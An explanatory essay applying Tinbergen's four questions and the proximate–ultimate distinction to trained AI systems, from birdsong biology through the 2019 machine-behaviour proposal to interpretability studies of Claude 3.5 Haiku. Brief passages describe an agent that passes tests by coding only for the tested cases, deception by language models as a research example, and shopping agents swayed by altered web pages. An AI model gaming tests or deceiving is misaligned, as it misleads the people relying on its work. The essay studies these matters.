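# Tinbergen's Four Questions and the Proximate–Ultimate Distinction Applied to Trained AI Systems

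## The four questions and the two kinds of cause in biology

Biologists use Tinbergen's four questions to explain behaviour: how does it work, how does it develop in the individual, what is it for, and how did it evolve? Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who helped found ethology (the biological study of behaviour), set them out in 1963. Biologists often sort the answers into proximate and ultimate causes, a distinction that Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, had made prominent in 1961. Proximate causes make an individual behave as it does now, while ultimate causes lie in the history of selection that gave the individual its dispositions.

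Tinbergen and Mayr were writing about organisms. Some computer programs get their behaviour from training rather than from a programmer's step-by-step instructions. In 2019, Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors proposed a field, machine behaviour, that would ask Tinbergen's questions about AI systems. Whether the questions keep their meaning when applied to AI systems depends on details of the biology that short summaries tend to omit, especially what biologists mean by "function" and "ultimate".

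### Mayr's warbler

Mayr began by asking why a warbler that had spent the summer at his place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes, which he considered equally legitimate. The first is ecological, since the warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. The second is genetic. The warbler has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli by leaving, whereas the screech owl that nests next to it lacks this constitution and stays all year. Third, the warbler's physiology links migration to day length, so it was ready to leave once the days had shortened to a certain length. Finally, a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over on 25 August, and because the bird was already prepared, the drop in temperature triggered its departure.

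The cold front and the physiological response to shortening days are the proximate causes. The ultimate causes are the winter's lack of food and the inherited disposition, which in Mayr's account were built into the animal by many thousands of generations of natural selection. Mayr also explained the contrast by comparing DNA to a computer program. Proximate causes govern how an individual responds to its immediate surroundings, and ultimate causes explain how the program it was born with came about.

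The terms "proximate" and "ultimate" predate Mayr. Taborsky, in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, traces the separation to J. R. Baker's 1938 essay on breeding seasons and notes that Tinbergen had used it in a 1951 textbook. Mayr added a division of labour between two kinds of biologist. "Functional biologists" ask "how?" and isolate a part to experiment on it, much as a physicist would, while "evolutionary biologists" ask "why?" and look for the history behind a trait. The label "functional" is unfortunate, as Nesse (2019) points out in *Tinbergen's four questions*, because it is Mayr's evolutionary biologists who study what a trait is for.

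Mayr thought that an inherited program could leave room for learning, and he illustrated this with two birds. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one, because it inherits a definite picture of its kind. A newly hatched goose inherits only the capacity to acquire such a picture, and it accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Proximate causes therefore explain what a particular gosling ends up following, while there is an ultimate explanation for why goslings can learn this at all, and only at a certain age.

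### Tinbergen's questions and the song of birds

Tinbergen wrote *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* for the sixtieth birthday of Konrad Lorenz, his fellow founder of the field. He took three of his four questions from the British biologist Julian Huxley, who had called causation, survival value and evolution the major problems of biology, and added ontogeny, the development of the individual. In *Was Tinbergen an Aristotelian?*, Hladký and Havlíček (2013) find Huxley's three questions in his 1942 book, where he calls them separate fields of discourse that may overlap. They also find the four questions surprisingly parallel to Aristotle's four causes, with the large difference that Aristotle's living world does not evolve. They know of no place where Huxley or Tinbergen mentions Aristotle.

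Ethologists in 1963 worked mostly on causation and to some extent on development. Many thought survival value could only be guessed at. Tinbergen responded by citing an experiment he and his colleagues had done on black-headed gulls, which carry the broken shell away from the nest after a chick hatches. The team laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and predators found more of the eggs that had a shell close by. Tinbergen wanted ethologists to give all four problems equal attention and then combine the answers.

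Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a textbook chapter, opens with the standard classroom example, "Why does a bird sing?" In terms of mechanism, a bird sings because changes in day length have altered its hormone levels and, at the moment of singing, because air is passing through its singing organ, the syrinx. A chain of brain areas links the hormones to the syrinx. In songbirds, an area called HVC sends precisely timed signals to a second area, RA, whose cells drive the nerves that control the syrinx and the breathing muscles. A canary with damage to HVC loses most of its song.

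How the bird acquired its particular song is a separate question. White-crowned sparrows raised out of earshot of adults still sang, but their songs were simple and abnormal. Young birds that heard recordings of their own species in the first weeks of life sang a fair copy months later, whereas the same recordings had little effect on older birds. Sparrows that had heard a model but lost their hearing before they began to practise also sang abnormally. So the sparrow first memorises a song and later works towards it by listening to itself.

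Testing function requires a different kind of experiment. Biologists removed male great tits from their territories and played recorded song through loudspeakers in some of the empty ones. New males moved into the silent territories sooner. In a similar test with flycatchers, nest boxes with recorded song attracted more females than silent boxes did. So song currently keeps rivals away and attracts mates, at least in these species.

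The evidence for the question of evolution comes from comparing species. Songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds learn their vocalisations, while most other birds apparently do not. The eastern phoebe, which belongs to the songbirds' sister group, sings normally even when raised without an adult to copy. Biologists infer from the distribution of learners on the family tree that vocal learning arose more than once. Such a comparison yields a sequence of forms, which can be correct whatever the song's function.

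Tinbergen's four questions usually appear in a two-by-two table, although he did not arrange them in any order himself. Nesse's version of the table is the best known. One axis separates "how" from "why", and the other separates explanations of a trait as it stands from explanations of how it arose through a sequence of earlier states.

| | Present state | Historical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **How? (proximate)** | Mechanism: what produces the behaviour when it occurs? *HVC, RA, hormones and the syrinx* | Development: how did this individual acquire it? *Memorising a model, then practising by ear* |
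| **Why? (evolutionary)** | Function: what is the behaviour for? *Keeping rivals out, attracting mates* | Evolution: from what earlier forms did it descend? *Learned song arose in a few separate lineages* |

The table works as a checklist, but its four questions overlap. Taborsky objects that they are not separate at all, because survival value helps drive evolution, and development has its own mechanisms, affects survival and itself evolves. Taborsky would rather treat development as a further dimension, along which one can ask all the other questions again. Tinbergen might not have minded, since he had called his own classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

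### Answers that do not compete

The scheme helps prevent disputes in which biologists treat compatible explanations as rivals. Mayr took his example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of legs in a tadpole as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that J. F. Gudernatsch had made the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, grow legs by feeding them thyroid gland. Loeb thought this experiment had replaced the older explanation. Mayr disagreed, because thyroid hormone is a proximate cause of the legs and the advantage of legs on land is an ultimate one. Both explanations can be true, and biologists need both to understand the legs.

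Bergman and Beehner point out in *Leveling with Tinbergen* that nobody needs to choose between saying that chimpanzees eat fruit because it tastes sweet and saying that they eat it because it supplies energy. Hladký and Havlíček recall that evolutionary psychologists and human behavioural ecologists argued fiercely in the 1990s. The arguments cooled when people noticed that the psychologists were mainly studying proximate mechanisms and the ecologists ultimate causes. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, still starts from the rule that the two kinds of explanation don't compete.

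The rule applies only to answers to different questions. Two answers to the same question do compete, so if HVC drives the song, a theory that some other area drives it is wrong. An answer to one question can also be evidence about another. Charles Darwin noticed that the open seams in a young mammal's skull ease its birth, but that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too. This fact about ancestry undermines the claim that the seams arose as an adaptation to birth, but not the claim that they are useful to mammals now.

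### Selection, adaptation and traits that are for nothing

Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, defines natural selection as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations. It needs individuals that differ, differences that offspring inherit, and an effect of those differences on how many offspring there are. Fitness is the measure of that effect: roughly, the number of surviving offspring that bearers of a variant leave on average. In the simplest case, where offspring copy their single parent, a variant with share *p* of the population and fitness *w* has in the next generation the share

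*p*′ = *p* · *w* / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose that one bird in ten carries a variant that leaves 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that the others leave. Its share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent in one generation, and to about 93 per cent after fifty. Shares also change by luck, particularly in small populations, and biologists call this drift. A variant can spread by drift without being of any use.

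*Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) defines an adaptation as a trait that exists because natural selection has favoured it. The eye-blink reflex is an adaptation for protecting the eye because it protected the eyes of ancestors and so raised their fitness. Because the definition depends on a trait's history, a trait can be an adaptation without still being adaptive. The book's example is the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, a service people no longer need. Some physiologists now think the appendix has a role in immunity, which would make it a poor example but would not undermine the distinction. A structure that persists after losing its use is called a vestige, and the sightless eyes of cave fish are a safer example.

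Other traits never had a use of their own. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and selection acted on haemoglobin's ability to carry oxygen, not on its colour. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin named such by-products spandrels in 1979, after the triangular spaces that appear wherever a builder sets a dome on round arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold fine mosaics, but they exist because of the dome and arches, not to hold the mosaics. A by-product or an old adaptation can later take on a new use, and is then called a co-opted trait, or exaptation. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or served for display, before any of them flew. Darwin's skull seams are another example of exaptation.

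What an animal learns does not generally change the DNA it passes on, and this will matter for the comparison with machines that learn. In most animals the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the germ line, separate early from the rest of the body, and there is no general route by which changes to the body can rewrite the DNA in them. Mayr called the inheritance of acquired characteristics "quite unthinkable" on the model of genetic codes. A sparrow that has learned a song passes on the capacity to learn, but its sons must hear a song and practise it themselves. This barrier, named after the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, has gaps. Plants have no such early separation, and in animals some chemical marks on DNA do pass from parent to offspring. Songs also pass from one generation to the next, but this happens because young males copy older ones, not because practice changes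 the genes they inherit.

### What "ultimate" means

Many textbooks use Mayr's two kinds of cause as the two rows of the table of Tinbergen's questions. This works well enough for mechanism and development, since Mayr assigned everything to do with decoding the DNA program in an individual to the functional biologist. Function and evolution, in the lower row, fit his division less well.

Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that "proximate" and "ultimate" have come to stand for two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between a trait's mechanism and its adaptive function. An "ultimate" cause can therefore answer "how come?", a question about the past, or "what for?", a question about use. Mayr mainly meant the first distinction, while many evolutionary biologists use his terms for the second. Haig recommends dropping the term "ultimate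 cause" because it is ambiguous.

The ambiguity does no harm in the warbler's case, because the history of its migration matches its present use. The warbler's ancestors left before winter and survived, while birds that stayed behind tended to starve, which answers "how come?". The warbler avoids starving by leaving now, which answers "what for?". The two answers differ when a trait's history differs from its use. A variant that spread by drift has an answer to "how come?" but none to "what for?". A co-opted trait may have a real present use that does not explain how the trait first arose.

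Mayr's text gives Haig some support. Mayr says that "why?" may mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and that the evolutionist means the historical question, "how come?". Scholl and Pigliucci are less sure. They find at least four things that Mayr might have been separating (questions, times, types of cause, scientific disciplines), and they think the original article does not support a division into past and present causes. Mayr came to prefer "evolutionary" to "ultimate", as Nesse notes, which is why the lower row of the table is so often labelled "evolutionary".

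By contrast, Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, reserves "ultimate" for function. On this view, a proximate explanation gives the mechanism of an adaptation, an ultimate explanation gives its rationale, and the two are complementary. Gardner is responding to Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), who grant in *More on how and why* that Mayr's distinction still has explanatory value but complain that it led biologists to think development irrelevant to evolution. They would put more weight on reciprocal causation, in which a behaviour changes the conditions that later select it. Gardner replies that they have read Mayr too literally. If "ultimate" covers every process that operated in a lineage's past, then random drift can supply an ultimate explanation, and proximate and ultimate explanations overlap so much that the distinction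 becomes meaningless.

Gardner is right that a pure accident of ancestry doesn't explain what a trait is for. This is a reason to ask "what for?" separately, but "how come?" is still worth asking, because drift can explain why a population has the traits it has. If "ultimate" means only adaptive rationale, the lower right-hand cell of the table has no name, and a biologist who finds a trait with no rationale may be tempted to invent one. Haig's remedy of stating which of the two questions is at issue seems better and takes little effort.

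The term "function" needs the same care. In a review for the fiftieth anniversary of Tinbergen's paper, Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland proposed replacing his dated phrase "survival value" with "current utility". Randolph Nesse preferred "adaptive significance", and objected that students who hear "current utility" start to say that noses are for holding up spectacles. Bateson and Laland answered that Tinbergen's own experiments measured how a trait benefits its bearer in the present, and that science can study present benefit most directly. Each side is asking a real question. The loudspeaker experiment in the great tits' territories tested what song does now. It is plausible that song exists because it did the same for earlier generations, but showing this requires further evidence.

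Bergman and Beehner would redraw the whole scheme around this point. They group mechanism, development and evolutionary history as causes, which come before a behaviour, and set function apart as its consequences, which come after. Tinbergen had once proposed nearly the same division in a little-remembered note. To show where selection fits, Bergman and Beehner imagine stones dropping through a series of sieves into piles of similar size. Breakage and erosion explain the size of a particular stone, while the holes in the sieves explain why its pile contains stones of that size. Like the sieves, selection sorts individuals without shaping them. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, makes the corresponding distinction between the mechanistic causes that act in an individual and the statistical causes that act on a population.

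The sieve analogy understates selection in one respect, as Bergman and Beehner acknowledge. Unlike stones in a sieve, organisms that survive one round of selection reproduce and supply the variation for the next. Repeated sorting can therefore lead to forms, such as an eye, that no single round of variation would have produced.

### Networks and their training

The machines in question are mostly artificial neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, passes them through many layers of simple operations, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. Engineers normally fix the architecture before training, which then sets the weights.

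Training needs a loss, a number that says how wrong the network's output is. For a network that predicts text the usual loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. A computer works out the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

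*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η ∇*L*(*w*(old))

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L* for the average loss over a batch of examples, ∇*L* for the gradient and η for the step size. The computer repeats this with new examples, often hundreds of thousands of times or more. Most developers use refinements of this rule that work on the same principle.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the network learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue from the pretrained weights with a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers to questions, or scores that people or other programs have given to the network's own answers. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment, and they can later run these, compare them or use one as the starting point for a new model. Once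 a model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the network's input.

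## The 2019 proposal for a science of machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour*, a review published in *Nature* in April 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues asked researchers to study machines empirically, as ethologists study animals, and to treat them as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". The review uses "AI agents" to mean any algorithm that makes decisions, from simple rules for buying and selling shares to the software of a driverless car, so neural networks are only some of the machines it covers.

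In an interview published in Quanta Magazine as *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan, a computational social scientist, traced the idea to a conversation with Manuel Cebrian in October 2017. Rahwan wondered why his friend Iain Couzin, a leading researcher of animal behaviour, was not studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied AI algorithms. Couzin became one of Rahwan's 22 co-authors on the proposal, alongside economists, psychologists, roboticists and an anthropologist.

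### Why they wanted a new field

By 2019 algorithms ranked news, scored loan applicants, set prices in online shops, traded on financial markets, guided police patrols and matched people for dates. Rahwan and colleagues argued that nobody could work out the effects of these algorithms from the programs alone. The code that specifies a network's architecture and training can be short, but the trained network is so complex that its makers struggle to explain how it turns an input into an output. Companies also often keep the code, the model and the training data secret. Access to them would not be enough, because some behaviour appears only once a program interacts with people and other programs, and because an algorithm can change its environment.

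The people who studied these systems were mostly the people who built them. As Rahwan and colleagues point out, computer scientists and engineers rarely receive training in experimental method, sampling or drawing causal conclusions from observation. Behavioural scientists do, but they are less able to judge whether an AI technique suits a problem. Engineers also tend to measure performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, because they want to raise the score.

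Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine an imaginary example of what a benchmark can miss. In it, driverless cars have eliminated 90 per cent of fatal accidents, but in the fatal accidents that remain, one maker's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians as other cars do. Every component may have passed its tests, but an economist who knew nothing about the engineering could find the pattern in the accident figures.

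The proposed field would cover machines whose behaviour does not follow completely from their design. Washing machines are of little interest because engineers can predict nearly everything they do, including their faults. But even a very simple program that reposts other people's messages may be of great interest, because its effects depend on how people and other programs respond.

### The four questions, adapted

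Rahwan and colleagues kept the two-by-two table in which biologists usually set out Tinbergen's questions, and rewrote its cells for machines. In paraphrase, their version reads:

| | Present behaviour | Historical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **How? (proximate)** | Mechanism: the computations and outside stimuli that produce the behaviour | Development: how a type of machine acquires the behaviour, through engineering, training or its own experience |
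| **Why? (ultimate)** | Function: the consequences that make the behaviour persist, because it appeals to users or companies or fits its environment in some other way | Evolution: the incentives and market forces that made the behaviour spread, within technical and institutional limits |

Mechanism is the easiest of Tinbergen's four questions to apply to machines. Early trading programs followed simple rules for when to buy and sell. A poker program's play may depend on how it represents the state of the game, or on how it evaluates the tree of possible continuations. When a driverless car changes lanes, the explanation includes its driving algorithm, how finely its sensors resolve the road, how accurately it detects objects and how quickly the steering responds. Mechanism therefore includes the machine's body and surroundings as well as its program.

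Rahwan and colleagues list three ways a machine can acquire a behaviour under the heading of development. Engineers may build it in through design choices, such as the step size used in training or the wiring of a convolutional network, which scans images with small repeated filters. They may also shape it by choosing the training data, as when people label the pictures an image classifier learns from. Or the machine may acquire it from experience. A trading program trained by reinforcement learning (with rewards instead of correct answers) can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from its own past trades and the market's response, even though its reward is long-term profit.

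"Machine behaviour" explains function by what makes some machines more common than others. A successful trading strategy spreads when developers take it to a new company or rivals observe and reverse-engineer it. A social media site that maximises engagement may outlast one that does not. Buyers may avoid a driverless car that does not put its passengers first. Sometimes a behaviour's function is to cope with other machines. When attackers design inputs that fool an AI system and its developers respond, the exchange may come to resemble the one between predators and prey.

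Finally, evolution covers how earlier machines influence later ones. The bones of the human hand still follow the plan of a fish's fin, although the hand no longer serves for swimming. Similarly, early decisions about microprocessors still constrain computing. Traditions such as neural networks make some new algorithms easier to reach than others, and an algorithm may attend to certain features of its input only because they mattered in an early success. Rahwan and colleagues add that some behaviour may spread because it is easy to modify and persists through small changes.

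### Where the mapping is loose

Rahwan and colleagues discuss software updates under both development and evolution. They count an upgrade that designers send to a machine in service as part of its development. Under evolution, they describe how a useful "mutation" in one driverless car could spread at once to millions of others through a software update. Both descriptions can be right, because an update changes how a single car behaves during its working life and also replaces one variant with another across the fleet. Biologists seldom face this problem, because what one animal learns does not rewrite the genes of all the others. Anyone who applies the scheme to machines must first decide whether the individual is the car, the version of the software or the fleet.

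Architecture and data also fall under both development and evolution. The wiring of a particular network counts as development because a programmer chose it, while the tradition of using neural networks counts as evolution because programmers took it over from their predecessors. An engineer who picks a convolutional network for a car's camera is both making a design choice and continuing that tradition. Choosing a dataset is development, but if one company shares its dataset with another, the data becomes part of what the second company's cars inherit. For a bird, fertilisation roughly separates what the individual inherits from what happens to it afterwards. Machines have no obvious equivalent, and the table further blurs the boundary by referring to how a "type of machine" acquires its behaviour, whereas Tinbergen asked about an individual.

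The proposal uses "function" ambiguously, in the way that divided Nesse from Bateson and Laland. In the text, a behaviour's function is what it currently does for "particular human stakeholders", but in the table it is the consequences that cause the behaviour to persist. The first is present usefulness and the second is close to a selected effect, and they can differ. If a site keeps its ranking algorithm because engagement brings in money, engagement is the function in the table's sense, and any filter bubbles, in which users see mostly what they already agree with, are by-products.

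Asking what a machine's behaviour is for also requires asking whom it benefits. In animals, the relevant fitness is the animal's own, but Rahwan and colleagues say that the success of institutions ultimately drives the spread of machine behaviour. A car that protects its passengers above all else serves the buyer and the manufacturer, but it may endanger a pedestrian.

The table's cell for evolution has a different problem. It lists "incentives and market forces", which explain why a behaviour spread, but the cell for function already covers nearly the same thing. The accompanying text treats evolution better than the table does, because its examples of microprocessors and design traditions concern descent. A historian of software could establish which program came from which without knowing anything about the incentives.

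### The differences they conceded

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged that machine behaviour evolves differently from animal behaviour. Most animals inherit their genes from two parents in one event, whereas developers can take code from one source, a network design from another and training data from a third. Human institutions also alter how machines inherit traits, because patents may forbid developers to copy a trait and privacy law may deny a machine information that it would otherwise use.

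Algorithms also have "a designer with an objective in the background". Natural selection has no designer, so Tinbergen needed an experiment to find out why gulls remove eggshells. Researchers studying a machine can sometimes ask its designer. The answer is evidence about function, but it may be incomplete because a program may survive for reasons its designer never had in mind.

Machine behaviour can also spread in a way that differs greatly from natural selection. Even a favourable genetic variant needs many generations to spread through a population, but a carmaker can install a new routine in every car overnight, whether or not it has done better than the old one in any of them.

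In their closing discussion, Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, since machines may have forms of intelligence unlike anything in biology. They also note that researchers can dissect and modify AI systems more easily and thoroughly than many living systems. This helps in studying behaviour, because a developer who has kept a checkpoint can retrain the network from that point with one thing changed, while a biologist cannot raise the same gull twice.

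### Single machines, collectives and people with machines

Researchers can ask each of the four questions at three scales. Rahwan and colleagues compare these scales to studying a species, the interactions among its members, and its relations with the wider environment.

Researchers can study individual machines by observing the same system under different conditions. A program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, for instance, may behave unexpectedly on cases unlike those in its training data. Researchers can also compare how different machines behave under the same condition, for example by giving several advertising platforms identical inputs.

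Groups of machines can behave in ways that no single machine does. Robots that follow simple local rules can form swarms. Trading programs respond to one another faster than human traders can, and their interactions have contributed to flash crashes, which are sudden, unintended collapses in price. Someone who examined each program separately might find no fault in any of them, because the mechanism of the crash is the interaction between them.

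The widest scale includes people as well as machines. Laboratory experiments had already found that simple bots can improve coordination within a group of humans, and that bots can cooperate with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Outside the laboratory, people use algorithms to make decisions, and those decisions then become training data for the same algorithms. Rahwan and colleagues thought such loops urgently needed study. They illustrate each scale, but do not work through all twelve kinds of explanation that come from asking four questions at three scales.

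### Objections

One objection sent to *Nature* in 2019 was that cybernetics had already done what the proposal called for. Cybernetics is the study of feedback, in which the results of a system's actions return to it as inputs. Researchers have applied it to machines, organisms and societies since the 1940s. Its founders included the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, recounts that they knew no single discipline could build the field.

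The objection is strong against any claim that the field was new, particularly at the scale where people and machines influence each other. Rahwan had partly conceded this when he told Quanta Magazine that the group had labelled a field more than invented one. The objection is weaker against the four questions, because they distinguish how a system acquired its behaviour from what it inherited, which a description of a feedback loop does not do by itself.

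Others disliked the vocabulary. In an interview, Rahwan mentioned Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, who opposes giving machines agency because it takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. Rahwan answered that scientists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without crediting them with free will. Rahwan and colleagues similarly argue that when a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible, yet it still helps to know how dogs behave. These comparisons show that studying behaviour is compatible with human responsibility, but companies may still blame their algorithms. Rahwan's remark in the same interview that machines increasingly "have agency" could make that easier.

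Rahwan and colleagues also anticipated the complaint that talk of agents distracts from their training data. They agreed that no behaviour can be fully separated from the environment that shaped it, and concluded that researchers should observe machines in many environments.

Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that the word "behavior" appealed because it puts observable characteristics ahead of unobservable ones. This emphasis fits awkwardly with the table, a quarter of which is about mechanism, much of it inside the machine. Readers also interpreted the disciplinary label differently. The magazine's headline called Rahwan an anthropologist, and scholars on a humanities mailing list were discussing an "ethnography" of AI until Royar (2019), in *more on ethnography of AI systems*, pointed out that the article proposes an ethology.

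### How researchers have used the scheme

Most writers on AI who cite the four questions do not apply them. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, Rahwan's research centre presents them as a way to organise the field, but then covers topics such as cooperation between humans and machines and the effect of AI on human culture without sorting them by question. OpenEvo offers the questions to schools in its teaching project *Machine Behavior & Agency*, and sensibly asks for a critical comparison of machines with organisms.

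The fullest restatement comes from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who wrote for researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Under development, they ask which engineering methods produce a machine's behaviours and how these behaviours change over its "lifetime". They note that mechanism is already the field's standard concern. Under function, they ask what purpose a machine serves or what consequences it has, and why some features of models prevail over others. Under evolution, they ask which incentives shaped the dominant models.

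This version has the same weakness as the 2019 table, and here it is easier to see. Function and evolution have both become questions about selection, and descent from particular earlier models is almost absent. He and colleagues also suggest in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its input, as an example of development. This is debatable because the weights do not change, so in-context learning could equally be considered part of the mechanism by which a trained network responds.

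After listing the questions, He and colleagues organise the rest of their paper by a different scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A cash register, for example, solves addition. It may do so by adding digits from the right and carrying, using either gears or chips. The paper's main worked example, deception by language models, follows Marr's levels. He and colleagues ask what deceptive behaviour does within a model's behaviour as a whole, and they would vary the training data to see what difference it makes, so the example covers function and development but not ancestry.

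*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) has a similar gap. It argues that developers should test AI agents by how they act, not only by whether they succeed. The agents it discusses are mostly language models that operate websites, computers or financial platforms. Two agents asked to fix a bug might both pass every test, even if one corrects the underlying fault and the other writes code that handles only the cases in the tests.

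Cherep and colleagues put the problem formally. Let π be an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, let *M*(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be a property that matters, such as robustness. The score does not identify the property if there are two policies for which

*M*(π₁) = *M*(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

A behavioural test adds a measurement *B*, derived from the agent's actions, such that whenever φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), also *B*(π₁) ≠ *B*(π₂). For the bug, *B* might be the size and structure of the changes to the code. Two agents may also differ on *B* without differing in φ, the property of interest, so somebody still has to interpret the result.

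In a related study, members of the same group intercepted the pages of an online shop and altered prices, ratings and persuasive cues before an agent saw them. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these. Cherep and colleagues cite Tinbergen twice but never go through the four questions or discuss the 2019 proposal. They want to know when an agent does something, why it does so under specific conditions and how its behaviour would change under others. All three questions, including the "why", are about what produces the behaviour now, so they belong to mechanism, studied from the outside. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) approaches mechanism from the inside, with five principles drawn from neuroscience for combining evidence about neurons, circuits and other parts of a network.

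None of these works asks all four questions about one behaviour of one system. Rahwan and colleagues did not do so either. They use a driverless car as an example under every heading, but the behaviour they discuss is different under most of them. For instance, they illustrate mechanism with the car changing lanes and function with the car protecting its passengers.

Researchers have answered some of Tinbergen's questions about trained networks without using his scheme. He et al. describe a 2018 experiment in which Geirhos and co-authors made pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Image-recognition networks relied more on texture than on shape. Later work by Hermann and co-authors suggested that this preference comes from the training data and not from the architecture. The 2018 experiment helped establish what triggers the networks' answers,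 which is part of the mechanism. The later work examined how the networks came to respond that way, which is a question of development.

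## Mechanism: what inside and around a system produces the behaviour

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every number it computes between an input and an output. In one sense, that record of billions of multiplications is a complete account of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot answered one question and declined another, or predict what it will do with a third. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this paradoxical, because researchers have full access to the formal system and still lack scientific knowledge of it.

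### What counts as a mechanism

The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses this definition to explain what researchers look for in neural networks. In birdsong, the brain areas HVC and RA are parts, sending timed signals is an operation, and the chain from HVC through RA to the syrinx is the organisation. An explanation of a network's behaviour should identify the network's parts, describe what each one does and show how they produce the output together.

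Researchers who call their work mechanistic do not always mean that it explains what produces a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word. In the strictest, a mechanistic study gives a causal account of how a network's intermediate states turn its input into its output. A looser use covers any study of a network's internals. The word can also refer to the work of a particular community of researchers, or to interpretability research in general.

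The strict use comes closest to Tinbergen's question about mechanism. It excludes studies that only find an internal signal correlated with some input, because the signal may have no effect on what the network does. It also excludes purely behavioural experiments. Tinbergen's question is wider in this respect, because his answer includes the outside stimulus. Some researchers are stricter still and accept only an unbroken causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early work in the field fails this standard.

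### Changing a feature while the network runs

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Small networks called MLPs sit between the attention heads and process the information at each token separately.

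Individual neurons are poor units for explaining a system's behaviour because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, meaning that many activations rise or fall together in fixed proportion.

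The basic experiment starts with a behaviour and two prompts, one that produces it and one that does not. The researcher records the activations on both and looks for a feature that differs between them. Before going further, the researcher predicts how the output should change if this feature is a cause of the behaviour. Then the network runs on the same prompt again, but partway through, the researcher alters the feature and lets the remaining layers finish. The simplest alteration adds a multiple of the feature's direction *v* to the activations *h*:

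*h*(new) = *h*(old) + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the output changes as predicted, the feature probably helps cause the behaviour. A careful researcher also tests random changes of the same size for comparison, because a large enough change anywhere will alter the output somehow.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. One case concerns hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and told the model to answer in one word. Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

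To find candidate features, the researchers first trained a replacement model, which imitates Claude's MLP layers using 30 million features that are easier to label than neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude itself. It also uses Claude's attention patterns without explaining them.

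In the graph for Batkin, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received direct input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. In the graph for Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group.

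If this hypothesis is correct, strengthening the known-answer features should make Claude invent a sport for Batkin. Claude did name a seemingly random sport, in one instance chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan prompt should make Claude less ready to answer, and it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same circuit helps explain an error that arose without the researchers inducing it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model had no correct paper to offer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

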